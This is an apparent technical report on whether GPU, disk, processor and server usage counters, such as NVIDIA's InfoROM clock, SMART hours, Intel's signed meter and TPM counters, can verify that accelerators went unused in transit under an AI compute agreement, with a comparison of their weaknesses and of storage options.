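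The numbers can also be wrong for innocent reasons. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output rapporterer forkert samlet SRAM-korrigerbar værdi* (2025), a support note in Danish, describes H100s that reported 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 lifetime corrected errors in their on-chip memory. That is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. A program may have subtracted one from zero without allowing for negative numbers, which would produce this value. Dell attributes the fault to an incorrect calculation and advises customers to install driver 570.124.06 or later.

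If site A has the faulty driver and site B the corrected one, the lifetime count would appear to fall from 18 quintillion to perhaps 3 during the journey, even though the counter never goes down. NVIDIA fixed another discrepancy in version 565, where the command-line tool and the library reported different numbers of errors. Inspectors can avoid most of these problems by using the same driver version at both sites and keeping the raw output.

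When part of a GPU's memory becomes unreliable, the driver can retire it, and one of NVIDIA's API calls returns the retired addresses with a timestamp for each. A retirement dated during the journey would be strong evidence that the chip was on, assuming the clock was accurate. Most chips would have no such entry, whether or not they had been used.

### Energy, programs and performance

NVIDIA describes the energy counter as the GPU's total consumption in millijoules since the driver was last reloaded. The counter therefore restarts from nearly zero when the inspector loads the driver at site B after the chip is shipped, so subtracting the departure reading from the arrival reading gives no information about the journey.

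The energy counter is more useful in a server that never stops. If an idle GPU draws 70 watts, it uses 23.5 kilowatt-hours in two weeks, while one working at 700 watts uses 235. If the black-box clock rose by exactly two weeks and the energy counter rose by 23.5 kilowatt-hours without restarting, an inspector could use the two readings to support a claim that the chip was on but idle. This still depends on the host reporting both numbers honestly.

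A restart of the energy counter would not be suspicious by itself, because the Linux driver unloads when no program is using it, and this resets the counter. A restart would need explaining only if the owner had agreed in advance to keep the driver loaded.

Per-process accounting comes closest to a record of what the GPU did. For each program that used the GPU, it stores how busy the chip was and how long the program ran. Newer versions of the library also return the number of utilisation samples and their sum. An inspector would learn much more from an entry for a nine-day job than from nine extra days on a clock.

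Accounting works only after an administrator turns it on, and it turns off again when the driver unloads. The list of programs has a fixed length, so new entries overwrite old ones, and an administrator can clear the entries for finished programs. A program's recorded time is zero while it is still running. If the operating system gives two successive programs the same identification number, only the later program's record remains available. These limits hardly matter to a university that wants to know which department used its GPUs, but they prevent an inspector from treating an empty list as evidence that a chip was not used.

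NVIDIA's library computes many of its performance counter figures from two snapshots, so they cover only the interval between the snapshots, and the chip must be running at both ends. The simpler utilisation figure gives the share of a sampling period in which at least one program was executing on the GPU. That period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product. A tiny program can therefore produce the same 100 per cent reading as a large training run. The figure can also be high when nobody is using the chip, because the driver cleans the error-corrected memory while starting up.

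Some newer counters keep running totals, such as the bytes sent and received over the connection to the host, or the microseconds the clock was slowed by heat or power limits. These could help an inspector compare a server's declared work with its actual work. For a crated chip, they have the same problem as the energy counter unless the manufacturer stores them in non-volatile memory. ManagedCuda's reference also includes an older call that freezes the counters on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. This may be convenient for measuring one part of a job, but a link looks unused while its counters are frozen.

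### Records outside the operating system

Large servers contain a second, smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. It monitors temperatures, fans and power supplies, and administrators can reach it over its own network connection even when the main operating system has crashed. Many controllers answer queries in a standard format called Redfish. On NVIDIA's eight-GPU boards, administrators can use Redfish to read an energy sensor for each GPU.

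Redfish defines a "lifetime reading" for sensors that accumulate a quantity such as energy. The standard's command for resetting a sensor's other statistics must leave the lifetime reading unchanged. This rule suits a counter meant to show total use, but few of the records on current hardware follow it. An inspector who obtained a lifetime energy total for each GPU could directly compare the totals at departure and arrival, without needing to know whether anyone had loaded a driver.

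A standard defines what the number should mean, but manufacturers choose whether to supply a lifetime reading and where to store it. If the controller stores the total in its own memory, the total stays with the server when a GPU is removed, and any energy the GPU uses in another server counts toward a different total. The controller also belongs to the owner, who installs its firmware. An inspector can use it as a second path that bypasses the host's operating system, which makes careless falsification easier to notice, but both paths depend on hardware that the inspected party controls.

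Sending a chip's readings elsewhere as they occur could expose a later rollback of its counters. NVIDIA supplies software that collects measurements from many servers, and in December 2025 it announced an optional fleet-monitoring service. Customers install an open-source program on their machines that sends data on usage, settings and errors to a portal NVIDIA hosts. An owner who later lowered a counter on a chip couldn't change the copies already in the portal.

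The portal couldn't show whether the chips were used during the journey. Chips send it no data while they are crated, but they also send none while running on a server without the monitoring program, so either case would leave the same two-week gap. The inspector would learn something only from the last entry before the gap and the first one after it, and those entries come from the same counters as a reading taken by hand.

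### AMD, Intel, Google and Huawei

AMD's accelerators keep running totals of energy use and of activity in their computing units and memory. The energy total updates every millisecond. Ordinary flash memory typically wears out after about 100,000 writes, so it would fail within two minutes if the chip saved every update there. The live total must therefore be in volatile memory, and it would be lost when the chip is unplugged for transport unless something copied it to permanent storage first.

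Some AMD boards keep a permanent record of damaged parts of the main memory in a small memory chip. As with NVIDIA's record of retired memory, a new entry would show that the accelerator had been on, but an unchanged list would prove little. According to the Linux documentation for AMD's driver, an administrator can erase the list through a debugging file, for example after a test that creates artificial errors.

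Intel's management interface for its data-centre GPUs returns energy in microjoules and the active time of each computing engine in microseconds, both with a timestamp. Software reads each counter twice and divides the difference by the elapsed time. Intel calls these counters "monotonic", but in a weaker sense than O'Gara and colleagues use. The number rises while the device runs, but is not guaranteed to survive two weeks without power. The interface also counts hardware errors, and a program can reset those counts to zero after reading them.

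Google reports different figures for its TPUs, showing cloud customers the share of time in which a TPU was processing, how heavily they used its matrix units, and how much of its memory was full. These figures measure current activity, and customers get them through Google's own software. An inspector would face an unusual difficulty because Google designs the chips, operates most of them, and runs the service that reports on them. With an H100 in someone else's data centre, NVIDIA can at least act as a third party that knows how the counter works.

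Huawei supplies a command-line tool for its Ascend accelerators that resembles nvidia-smi. It displays utilisation, power, temperature and memory errors, and can also clear the error counts. For an agreement between the United States and China, the lack of a common record across chips would matter as much as the weakness of any one chip's record. A rule based on NVIDIA's driver-loaded time could not be applied directly to AMD's energy total or Google's utilisation figures, so the parties would have to decide which changes in each chip's readings to treat as equivalent.

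### Can the host change the counts?

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) state in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use.

NVIDIA's public descriptions of its counters support much of what Monfared and colleagues say about resetting, suppressing and forging them. Restarting the driver resets the energy counter and the volatile error counts, which takes no special skill. Suppression can be as simple as leaving accounting off. An owner can forge any number that passes through their machine and isn't cryptographically signed, including the black-box clock unless inspectors read it on their own server. The claim is less certain for stored values, because NVIDIA has removed the ordinary way of clearing lifetime error counts on recent chips, and its entries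 for the black-box clock give no way to clear it. Monfared and colleagues use the claim to motivate an alternative, and their experiments concern that alternative, so an inspector can't use their paper to judge how hard it would be to change the InfoROM.

The proposed alternative, which does not rely on the GPU's own counters being accurate, is to give the GPU a task and time the answer. If the chip is busy with other work, the answer should come late. A remote computer, the challenger, sends a puzzle containing fresh random data so that nobody can prepare the solution in advance, then checks both the GPU's answer and how long it took. The challenger repeats this and accepts the chip's declared availability if the average time stays below a limit.

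They built four kinds of test, which they ran on NVIDIA GPUs of the Turing and Hopper generations:

- **A search puzzle.** The GPU tries inputs to a hash function, which scrambles data into an unpredictable number, until one gives a result below a target. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it takes 1/p attempts on average. The hash function needs a good deal of memory, so the search occupies both the computing units and the memory.
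- **A chain of calculations.** Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't shorten a chain. The GPU runs many chains side by side.
- **A matrix multiplication.** This uses the same units as AI training. The challenger checks the product with random vectors, which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.
- **A memory test.** The challenger stores a large block of random data in the GPU's memory and later asks for a calculation that reads it in an unpredictable order. If the owner has moved the block to the host's memory to make room for a model, the data must travel over a slower connection.

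The delay in the memory test is roughly the size of the data divided by the speed of the connection it moves over. For example, moving 10 gigabytes at 50 gigabytes per second adds 0.2 seconds. Monfared and colleagues waited a random time of up to 120 seconds before each test, so that the owner wouldn't know when to put the data back.

The search experiments ran on a T4, a small GPU from the Turing generation. Solution times over 1,000 puzzles followed an exponential distribution, as theory predicts, with many short times and a long tail of slow ones. Running TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters that took up about 2 gigabytes of memory, on the same chip slowed the answers moderately. Running Qwen2.5-7B, which took up about 9 gigabytes, slowed them more. The test could therefore detect that the GPU was doing other work, and the delay gave some idea of how much.

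One slow answer would be very weak evidence of a hidden load. The time to solve a puzzle follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so a single puzzle can easily take twice as long as expected by chance. Averaging over 300 puzzles, the number used in the experiments with language models, reduces the uncertainty to about 6 per cent, but a light hidden load could still cause too small a delay to detect. The chains of calculations took much more regular times. When Monfared and colleagues ran 256 chains in parallel, the times were tightly grouped and grew almost in proportion to the number of steps.

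These tests use energy, especially the first three, which keep the chip working throughout the monitoring period. The memory test needs to run only in occasional bursts. Monfared and colleagues describe the results as "heuristic indicators of usage" and don't claim full resistance to an adversary. Their method for recognising hardware uses small rounding differences in arithmetic, which can distinguish one GPU model from another but not two H100s, so an inspector relying on it couldn't rule out that an answer came from another chip of the same model.

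The main problem with using puzzles to check the shipment is that they measure only what a GPU is doing now, and a GPU in a crate can't receive one. At site B, a chip that had trained a model for twelve days would answer as quickly as one that had stayed packed for the whole fortnight. The tests could help support the weaker claim that a powered chip is doing no other work, since a steady stream of quick answers leaves less room for a hidden job. They can't replace a stored count for an interval nobody watched, and running them would also add to every counter the inspector wanted to see unchanged.

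The table compares the main records with the six conditions for trusting two equal readings.

| Record | 1. Covers all useful work | 2. Nobody can lower it | 3. Belongs to this chip | 4. Authentic and fresh | 5. Chip can't work without it | 6. Lost use is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA driver-loaded time | Only work under a driver that keeps the count | Unproven; no published reset command, but flash memory | Belongs to the board | Unsigned; better if read on the inspector's server | Unproven | Unknown without the flush interval |
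| NVIDIA lifetime memory errors | No; most work causes no error | NVIDIA's tool can't clear them on Ampere or later | Belongs to the board | Unsigned | No; ECC can be off | No |
| NVIDIA energy counter | Yes, while the driver stays loaded | No; restarts with the driver | Yes, if the host reports honestly | Unsigned | No | No; loses the whole journey |
| NVIDIA per-process accounting | Only programs run while it is on | No; administrators can clear it | Yes, if the host reports honestly | Unsigned | No; off by default | No |
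| NVIDIA performance counters | Only the units they watch | No; users can reset them | Yes, if the host reports honestly | Unsigned | No | No; most cover short intervals |
| Redfish lifetime energy | Yes, if the sensor works | The standard reset leaves it alone; other changes depend on the maker | Depends on where the maker stores it | No chip signature in the reading | No, if the chip can run in another server | Depends on how often the maker stores it |
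| AMD and Intel energy and activity totals | Energy yes; activity only for the units counted | No guarantee after a loss of power | Yes, if the host reports honestly | Unsigned in ordinary readings | Unproven | No, unless something stores the total |

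## Usage meters in disks, processors and server boards

Engineers built the counters on today's accelerators for owners who had no reason to falsify them. Some other computing hardware has meters that people can profit from falsifying. A dealer can sell a used disk as new by lowering its hour count, and a customer who pays for a processor by use saves money if its meter undercounts. Manufacturers have protected some of these meters much better than others.

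### Power-on hours in disks

Hard disks and solid-state drives (SSDs) keep a health record called SMART (Self-Monitoring, Analysis and Reporting Technology). It normally includes power-on hours, the total time the drive has been on, along with temperatures and error counts.

The definition of that total varies. Drives usually show it in whole hours, but on older types of drive the manufacturer chose the unit, and some count minutes or seconds, which software has to convert. NVMe, the standard for most modern SSDs, lets manufacturers leave out time in low-power states in which the drive can't read or write data. An SSD could therefore be plugged in for two weeks and show a rise of only a few hours without any fault or fraud. Such a count can support a claim that the drive did little work, but not that it never had power.

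*Used Seagate hard disks in circulation as new goods*, an article by the technology publisher Heise, describes a German buyer who received two 14-terabyte Seagate disks, sold as new, in January 2025. Their casings were slightly damaged, but their SMART values looked normal. A few days later he checked them with an option that shows more diagnostic data and found that they had already run for 10,000 and 15,000 hours. Replacements from another dealer had run for 22,000 hours, about two and a half years. Heise then ordered two disks without giving its name. The retailer cancelled the order, saying a quality check had found that the disks were used.

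The extra data came from a second log in the same drives, called FARM (Field Accessible Reliability Metrics), which Seagate had not created to catch fraud. *Introduction to HDD Field Accessible Reliability Metrics* (Burnett and Shumway, 2021), a Seagate presentation, describes training a model on daily copies of the log from customers' drives to predict which drives will fail. Seagate confirmed to Heise that people can reset SMART values, and said the hours in the FARM log were probably correct.

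gHacks' *How to verify Seagate hard drives running hours after used-sold-as-new scandal* (2025) reported that at least fifty Heise readers were affected by the end of January, and Heise's *Hard disk fraud* later counted almost 200. Some drives had logged over 50,000 hours, nearly six years, according to TechSpot's *Seagate HDD fraud also includes IronWolf Pro lineup, more details uncovered*. Seagate denied selling or distributing the fraudulent drives.

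The second log soon became unreliable. Heise's *Even more sophisticated* describes drives, at first 20-terabyte models, on which the fraudsters had also changed the FARM hours, so comparing the two totals no longer revealed the fraud. Seagate explained that FARM draws its data from several internal logs, and that someone with enough knowledge can clear those logs, which affects what FARM shows.

Buyers then turned to a third record, the operating time of each head, the part that reads and writes the disk. A free program now compares this record with the two totals. In an example that Heise prints, a drive passes with 2,863 hours in both totals and no more than 19 hours on any head. This is plausible because heads can rest while a drive is on. But a head can't work for 10,000 hours in a drive that has had power for only 20.

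Some of the best clues came from outside the drive. A production date more than about six months before the sale was a reason to look more closely. According to ITdaily, a warranty check also showed a drive's real age, because Seagate keeps those records itself. But fraudsters had manipulated serial numbers and attached counterfeit labels, so even with accurate records, a buyer could end up checking the warranty of a different drive.

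### Intel's meter for pay-as-you-go features

Intel built a stronger meter into some of its Xeon server processors. Its On Demand scheme, formerly called Software Defined Silicon, let customers activate extra features, such as circuits that speed up the copying or analysis of data, after buying the chip. Some licences were one-time purchases and others were metered. A customer with a metered licence has a reason to understate use, so Intel needed a record that the customer's software couldn't reduce.

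Intel (2022) calls this record a meter certificate. It contains the processor's identification number, the length of one tick (1,000 milliseconds by default) and a list of counters. The first is an "ever incrementing" count of the time the processor has been powered up. The others measure how long individual features have been used, in the same unit. An inspector who read the certificate twice would learn how long the processor had been on, and how long each metered feature had been in use, between the two readings.

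The processor keeps the certificate in non-volatile memory, and warning flags show when that memory has reached 50, 75 and 90 per cent of the updates it can take. Software can read the certificate but not write it, according to the Linux kernel documentation (2022). Start-up firmware can stop the operating system from reading the certificate, but an inspector would notice a missing reading at once.

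To check a reading, the checker first asks for the chip's digital certificate, which identifies its public key, and sends a challenge that only the holder of the matching private key can answer. It then requests a signed hash of the data in the meter's region of memory, a short number that changes whenever that data changes. Finally, the checker reads the meter certificate, computes its hash and compares the two hashes. The host carries these messages, but it can't alter the count without causing a mismatch.

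Intel's documentation assigns the checking to the server's root of trust, a small protected circuit that verifies the machine's other parts. *Add ioctl SPDM transport* (Box, 2024) proposed a change to Intel's Linux driver that would let ordinary software carry out the same exchange. Outside inspectors could then use the exchange too, if they trust Intel to have issued keys only to genuine processors.

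The meter's main weakness for detecting hidden use is its slow updates. Box (2024) notes in another change to the driver that the certificate outsiders can verify is updated only every eight hours. The change adds a way to read the current values between updates, but without the same verification. If the processor stores nothing between updates, a seven-hour session could leave no trace. An eight-hour gap hardly matters for a monthly bill, but in that time 1,000 H100s could do about 2.9 × 10²² FLOP, almost three times the draft agreement's monitoring threshold.

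Intel appears to have given up on the scheme. It archived the public documentation in November 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* describes the scheme as discontinued. Customers disliked paying to unlock parts of a chip they already owned, but that is not evidence that the meter itself was flawed. A specification cannot prove that the meter resists a skilled attacker, so a laboratory would have to test that on real processors.

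The meter also tracks the server's main processor rather than the accelerators in the shipment, so it wouldn't record their use if someone moved them to a different server. But the design meets several of the conditions that NVIDIA's black-box clock doesn't, because its count is signed and tied to a particular chip. Intel used this design in a commercial product to charge customers.

### AMD's overclocking fuse

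AMD's Threadripper 7000 workstation processors contain a fuse that blows permanently when someone enables overclocking, which means running the processor faster than its rated speed. Some earlier Threadripper Pro chips have one too, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD says overclocking blows hidden fuses on Ryzen Threadripper 7000*. If the processor later fails, its owner can't claim that overclocking was never enabled.

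The blown fuse is permanent, but it shows only that someone enabled the overclocking setting. TechPowerUp (2023) explains that the computer's start-up firmware blows the fuse when the user changes the setting, after showing a warning. The firmware doesn't measure the processor's speed, so the fuse blows even if the chip never runs any faster. The fuse would stay intact if the processor were overclocked without changing the setting.

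A power-up fuse would have the same weakness if ordinary firmware had to blow it, because someone could run the chip with different firmware and it would still look unused.

The fuse also caused an argument about what it meant for a chip's warranty. One motherboard displayed a warning that enabling overclocking would "effectively void the warranty". AMD replied that a blown fuse doesn't void the warranty, which excludes only damage caused by overclocking. It also said it would get its partners to correct such messages. AMD hasn't explained how it decides whether overclocking caused a particular failure. Governments would have a similar dispute over a blown power-up fuse unless they agreed beforehand what it entitles an inspector to do, such as demand test records or treat the chip as used.

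### Hour counters on server boards

Many servers can also count the hours they have been running. Intel, Hewlett-Packard, NEC and Dell's *Intelligent Platform Management Interface Specification* (2015), or IPMI, is a standard for managing servers through the baseboard management controller, and it includes a command that reads a power-on-hours count from the controller.

The controller's reply consists of two numbers, the minutes per tick and the number of ticks. At 60 minutes per tick, a count of 18,204 means 18,204 hours. A test suite from OpenBMC, a project that writes open-source firmware for these controllers, gives 60 minutes as the usual tick. Debian's *cmd_get_poh_counter.go*, part of a program that reads the counter, shows that the reply has no field for a signature.

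Under the standard, the counter records time when the server is fully running, and manufacturers may include some sleep states. The standard provides no command for clearing the count, since people mostly use it to settle warranty claims. But the controller's firmware keeps the count, and its programmers can misunderstand the rule. In *Implement IPMI POH functionality*, a discussion among firmware developers, one participant thought the count should return to zero whenever the server powers off. Another pointed to the standard and compared the counter to a car's odometer. If the developers had adopted the first view, every shutdown would have erased the server's recorded running time without anyone intending fraud.

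Even a correct IPMI power-on count describes the server, not its individual GPUs. When someone removes a GPU, the count stays with the server, as does an energy total stored in the server's controller. The count would be more useful for accelerators that are moved inside complete servers.

Manufacturers can also buy an hour meter as a separate part. The DS1682 is an eight-pin chip that records how long an input signal has been on and how many times it has switched off. Analog Devices' *DS1682 Total-Elapsed-Time Recorder with Alarm* lists it from $3.70 each in quantities of a thousand, so meters for the whole shipment would cost about $3,700, excluding installation. If the input followed the power supply of the accelerator's computing units, the DS1682 would count both their powered time and their power-ups.

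Maxim Integrated's *DS1682 Total-Elapsed-Time Recorder with Alarm* (2018), the chip's data sheet, gives its main properties:

- **Tick and range.** Time rises in steps of a quarter of a second, up to about 34 years. The counter then stops, so it can't pass its maximum and start again from zero. The separate event counter stops at about 131,000 events.
- **Accuracy.** The internal clock is typically accurate to 2 per cent. Over two weeks of continuous use this would be an error of almost seven hours, but it would be only five seconds in a four-minute inspection. A chip that stayed off has no use to measure wrongly.
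- **Retention.** The counts survive without a battery. The data sheet gives no guaranteed number of years, but it does limit each of three memory banks to 50,000 writes.
- **Locking.** The manufacturer can permanently write-protect both counts. Afterwards they continue to rise with use, but no command can change or clear them.

The recorder saves its counts only when the input signal goes off, and it then needs power for up to 300 milliseconds to finish writing. The data sheet therefore shows a small capacitor that powers the recorder during that time. Without the capacitor, a sudden loss of power could erase the count for the whole session, even if the accelerator had been on for thirteen days, whereas a meter that saved its count every hour would lose at most an hour.

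The lock doesn't protect the wiring, so a recorder whose input has come loose no longer measures use. Someone could also replace the recorder with another DS1682, because the chip can't sign its readings. Inspectors would have to seal the recorder to the board and check the connection.

The DS1683, a closely related part, has the same tick and 34-year range, but anyone who knows its four-byte password can rewrite the count, according to Maxim's *DS1683 Total-Elapsed-Time and Event Recorder with Alarm* (2012). It also ships with password protection off. A company that wants to restart the clock after a repair may prefer this. But if the accelerator's owner held the password, the count would be no more reliable to an inspector than an ordinary SMART record.

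### How much a second record helps

The Seagate case is good evidence that people will falsify a meter when they can write to it and profit from it, but weaker evidence that a second record will catch them. Buyers found the used drives because the FARM hours were still intact. A drive with every record convincingly altered would have looked new and not been counted, so the share of forgeries that the second log exposed is unknown.

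Unlike those buyers, an inspector has a reading from before the journey. Resetting a used disk's count to zero fools a buyer, who expects a new disk to show almost no hours. But an inspector who read 18,204 hours at site A would notice a reading of 12 at site B. If the owner could only clear the count, not choose its value, getting back to 18,204 would take about two years of continuous running.

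This would work less well for newer chips. A chip that left site A with 200 hours on its counter could be reset and run back up to 200 hours before it arrived, because a two-week journey lasts 336 hours. Inspectors could avoid the problem by requiring each chip to start with more hours on its counter than the journey will last, or by using a counter that nobody can clear.

A second record is most useful when a forger would have to falsify it separately. Suppose a forger has a one in ten chance of altering each of two records unnoticed. If the two attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding at both is one in a hundred. If both records draw on the same internal log, altering that log may change them together, and the chance stays near one in ten. The FARM log was separate enough from the SMART record to expose careless resets, but both were in the same drive and under the same person's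 control.

A copy of a meter's reading is harder to change when someone else holds it. Examples are the inspector's note of the first reading and the daily logs from customers' drives that Seagate stored to predict failures. Someone who can't alter the copy may try to make the device look like a different one, as the fraudsters did with false labels. The signed identity in Intel's meter would help here, because a new label doesn't change the chip's private key.

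The two records can also be checked against each other when they measure different things. Time spent working can't exceed powered time, just as a disk's heads can't run for longer than the disk. If a sealed recorder on an accelerator board shows four minutes of power during the journey, but the InfoROM shows 96 more hours with the driver loaded, at least one of them must be wrong. If the recorder shows 96 hours and the InfoROM four minutes, both could be right, because the board may have had power with no driver loaded. The owner would still have to explain why a crated accelerator had power for four days.

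## Keeping the count when the power is off

The meters in disks, processors and server boards all store their totals in non-volatile memory, and a counter for accelerators would have to do the same. The memory must withstand an update every hour or even every minute for years, and the stored total must never decrease, even if the power fails halfway through a write. The manufacturing processes used for the fastest chips offer few types of memory that meet all these requirements.

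### Which memories fit on an advanced chip

Small processors, such as those in cars and washing machines, usually have flash memory on the same piece of silicon as their logic. A flash cell stores a bit as electric charge behind an insulating layer, and this design is hard to shrink. Generations of chip manufacturing are named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. Design & Reuse's *Understanding the contenders for the Flash memory crown* calls on-chip flash below 28 nanometres extremely expensive and impractical. Semiconductor Engineering's *Embedded Flash Scaling Limits* reports that many people in the industry expect it to go no further than 22 nanometres.

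NVIDIA's H100 is made on a 4-nanometre process, and some newer accelerators are made on 3-nanometre ones. SemiWiki concludes from a survey of chip designers that putting flash on the chip is "not an option" for advanced processes.

*Flash Forward* (Seitzer and Thukral, 2024) names two replacements for flash memory, magnetic memory (MRAM) and resistive memory (RRAM). An MRAM cell consists of two thin magnetic layers with an insulator between them. Current passes more easily when the layers' magnetic directions match, so the cell's resistance shows whether it holds a 0 or a 1. A stronger current writes a bit by reversing the magnetic direction of one layer, which causes much less wear than moving charge in and out of a flash cell. MRAM is typically rated for anywhere from about a million writes to trillions, depending on whether the designers wanted long storage or speed. RRAM stores a bit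 by making or breaking a thin conducting path through an insulator.

MRAM is becoming available on manufacturing processes closer to those that accelerators use, but the designer of a 3-nanometre accelerator still can't rely on having it. Yole Group's *Market and Technology Trends* reported that TSMC, which manufactures NVIDIA's chips, was producing MRAM at 22 nanometres and preparing a 16-nanometre version, while Samsung planned to reach 8 nanometres in 2026 and 5 in 2027. According to TechInsights' *Embedded & Emerging Memory Technology Roadmap* (2026), TSMC and the chip maker NXP have since introduced the 16-nanometre version for cars. Nenni (2026), in *Advancing Automotive Memory*, describes an 8-nanometre MRAM that holds 128 megabits, far more than any counter needs.

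Manufacturers already build fuse memory into advanced chips to hold keys, serial numbers and repair records. It can't be turned back, which a counter requires, but each fuse works only once.

### A budget for five years

In rewritable memory, a 16-bit binary counter could count the hours in five years. It can reach 65,535, and five years contain 43,800 hours. Fuses can't store a binary count, because some bits have to return to 0 as the count rises and a blown fuse can't be reset. Going from 3 to 4, for example, changes 011 to 100, which clears two bits. A fuse counter must instead keep a tally, blowing one new fuse for each tick, the smallest step by which the count rises.

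A tally takes much more memory than a binary number. Over five years of continuous use, one fuse per hour takes 43,800 bits, or about 5.5 kilobytes, and one per minute takes 2,628,000 bits, or about 330 kilobytes. A block of eFuses typically holds only a few thousand bits, because each fuse needs a transistor large enough to blow it. Antifuses take less room, and blocks of them can reach about a million bits. An hourly tally is therefore realistic in antifuses but awkward in eFuses, and a per-minute tally is too large for most designs.

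Recording power-ups takes far fewer fuses. A chip switched on twice a day for five years needs 3,650, and data-centre chips usually restart less often than that. A faulty power supply could use up the fuses faster, so the designer would add spares.

Flash can hold binary numbers, so its limit is wear rather than capacity. Each erasure slightly damages the insulating layer, and manufacturers commonly rate the cells for about 100,000 cycles. A counter that rewrote the same cells every minute would exceed that after 69 days of use. Rotating the updates over several locations, each large enough for the whole number, spreads the wear. At 100,000 updates per location, 2,628,000 updates require at least 27 locations, which take up 108 bytes at four bytes each.

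Flash chips erase whole blocks, often of 4,096 bytes, so the counter can write 1,024 successive four-byte values into a fresh block of that size before it has to erase anything. Saving a value every minute for five years then takes about 2,570 erasures, well within the rating even if they all fall on one block. The design still needs a second block to keep the latest value safe while the other is being erased. EEPROM, a close relative of flash, can erase a few bytes at a time and often has a higher rating.

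A designer can also combine the two kinds of memory. The chip would blow one fuse for each day of powered time, or 1,825 over five years, and keep the minutes in flash. If damage or tampering put the flash count off by more than about a day, it would contradict the fuses.

| Memory | How it stores a bit | Writes per location | What a five-year minute count needs | On a 3- to 5-nanometre chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
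| eFuse | A strip that breaks | 1 | 2,628,000 fuses, far more than usual blocks hold | Yes |
| Antifuse | An insulator that starts to conduct | 1 | 2,628,000 bits, more than most blocks hold | Generally yes |
| Flash or EEPROM | Trapped charge | About 100,000, sometimes more | 27 locations at 100,000 writes | No, it needs a separate chip |
| MRAM | Magnetic direction | About a million or more | 3 locations at a million writes | Not yet |
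| Separate security chip | Usually flash or EEPROM | Depends on the maker | One counter with a high enough maximum | No, it is a chip of its own |

### Moving the count to a second chip

If the accelerator's own silicon can't hold flash, a second chip made with an older process can store the count. Semiconductor Engineering describes this solution for cars, with the flash chip either elsewhere on the board or in the same package as the processor. The second arrangement suits accelerators because their packages already contain several pieces of silicon. An H100's package, for example, holds its main memory in stacks of chips next to the processor.

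Some security chips have a built-in counter. One of Microchip's has two, each of which can count to 2,097,151, according to Microchip's *Counter Command*. That is enough to count hours for 239 years, or minutes for just under four. Once a counter reaches its limit, the chip returns an error at any attempt to count further. Losing power during an update never erases a count, though it may make the counter jump by more than one. Such a jump can only make the accelerator look busier than it was, so it can't create false evidence of non-use.

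The counter on another security chip, which Microchip describes on a separate page of the same name, stops at 10,000. That is enough to record five power-ups a day for five years, but a counter that recorded hours would reach this limit after 417 days of continuous use.

An ordinary flash chip has no protection against someone who removes it from the board and rewrites it. Intel's 2013 *Serial Flash Hardening Product External Architecture Specification (EAS)* adds counters to flash chips for this reason. Each chip has at least four 32-bit counters, and a counter that size can count minutes for about 8,000 years.

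During manufacturing, the flash chip's controller writes a secret key into the chip that nobody can read out again. To raise a counter, the controller sends the counter's current value and a check value computed from the key. The flash chip adds one only if both are correct. The specification has no command for subtracting from a counter or setting it to a chosen value. To read a counter, the controller sends a 96-bit tag, and the flash chip returns the tag and the count with another check value. The controller can change the tag each time so that it can reject old answers.

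Because both chips hold the same secret, only they can check these answers. An outside inspector would need the accelerator to check the count and sign it with the accelerator's own private key. The inspector would also want evidence about the manufacturer's test mode, which can erase the secret. The specification lets each manufacturer decide whether the counter keeps its value or returns to zero after the secret is erased.

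Intel assumes the same limit of 100,000 erasures, and notes that a 32-bit counter may therefore take up more than 32 bits of memory. Each flash chip reports the minimum interval between counter updates as 5 × 2ⁿ seconds, where the shortest possible interval is 5 seconds. A counter that updates every minute needs a chip with n no higher than 3, because n = 3 gives an interval of 40 seconds and n = 4 gives 80.

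Such chips are on sale. Winbond's *Add Multi-layer Authentication to Existing Designs with W25R* advertises flash with four of these counters as a direct replacement for standard parts, and Winbond lists AI servers among the intended uses. The industry body JEDEC has standardised the counter commands, according to Matti's *RPMC feature addition for v1.5*, which announces support for them in flashrom, a free program for reading and writing flash chips.

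A counter described as "monotonic" can still be reset or lose its value. Intel offers monotonic counters to small protected programs that run on its chipsets. These programs can reset their own counters to zero, and removing the computer's coin battery can erase a counter's value unless it has extra protection. To reduce wear on the flash memory, Intel limits each program to 100 increments or resets in a set period, which a counter that increments every minute would use up in 100 minutes.

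### Counters in TPMs

Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that holds keys and signs statements about how the machine started. Like Intel's On Demand meter, a TPM on the main board belongs to the server, not the accelerator, but its design is still useful here. *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the standard from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), explains in detail how to keep a count through power failures.

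A TPM has a value called Clock, which rises by one every millisecond while the TPM has power. To limit wear, the TPM keeps Clock in working memory and saves it to permanent memory periodically. The standard allows up to 2²² milliseconds, or about 70 minutes, between saves. At that interval, five years of continuous use would take about 37,600 writes, which a single flash location can survive. Settings in the source code of iPXE, an open-source program for starting computers over a network, give an interval of about four seconds, which would take 38 million writes over five years.

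This kind of wear is a practical concern. Kiszka (2025) proposed adding a warning to Linux that TPMs can wear out, especially those implemented in firmware. By default, Linux asks the TPM for random numbers once a minute, and each request may cause the TPM to save the time. One write a minute for five years is 2,628,000 writes, the same number as for the minute counter.

Buyers can't easily look up how much wear a TPM's memory can take. The general TPM standard sets no required lifetime for the memory, since this depends on temperature, voltage and the computer around it (TCG, 2025). TCG (2025), a draft standard for TPMs in PCs, instead sets a minimum amount of data that a TPM must be able to write over its life. TPMs may also slow down or temporarily refuse updates that come too quickly.

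TPM users can also create their own counters, which can only rise. Deleting a counter and creating a new one doesn't produce a lower number, because the TPM stores the highest value of any deleted counter and starts new ones above it. Clock is weaker in this respect, because clearing the TPM for a new owner resets Clock to zero.

### Use that disappears between flushes

NVIDIA's black-box clock can lose what it has counted since its last flush, and so can any counter that saves its value only every T seconds. After n power cuts, up to n × T seconds of use may go unrecorded. With the TPM's longest interval, each cut could hide up to 70 minutes of use. At the speed assumed for the shipment, 1,000 H100s could do about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, so three cuts could hide more than the draft agreement's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP.

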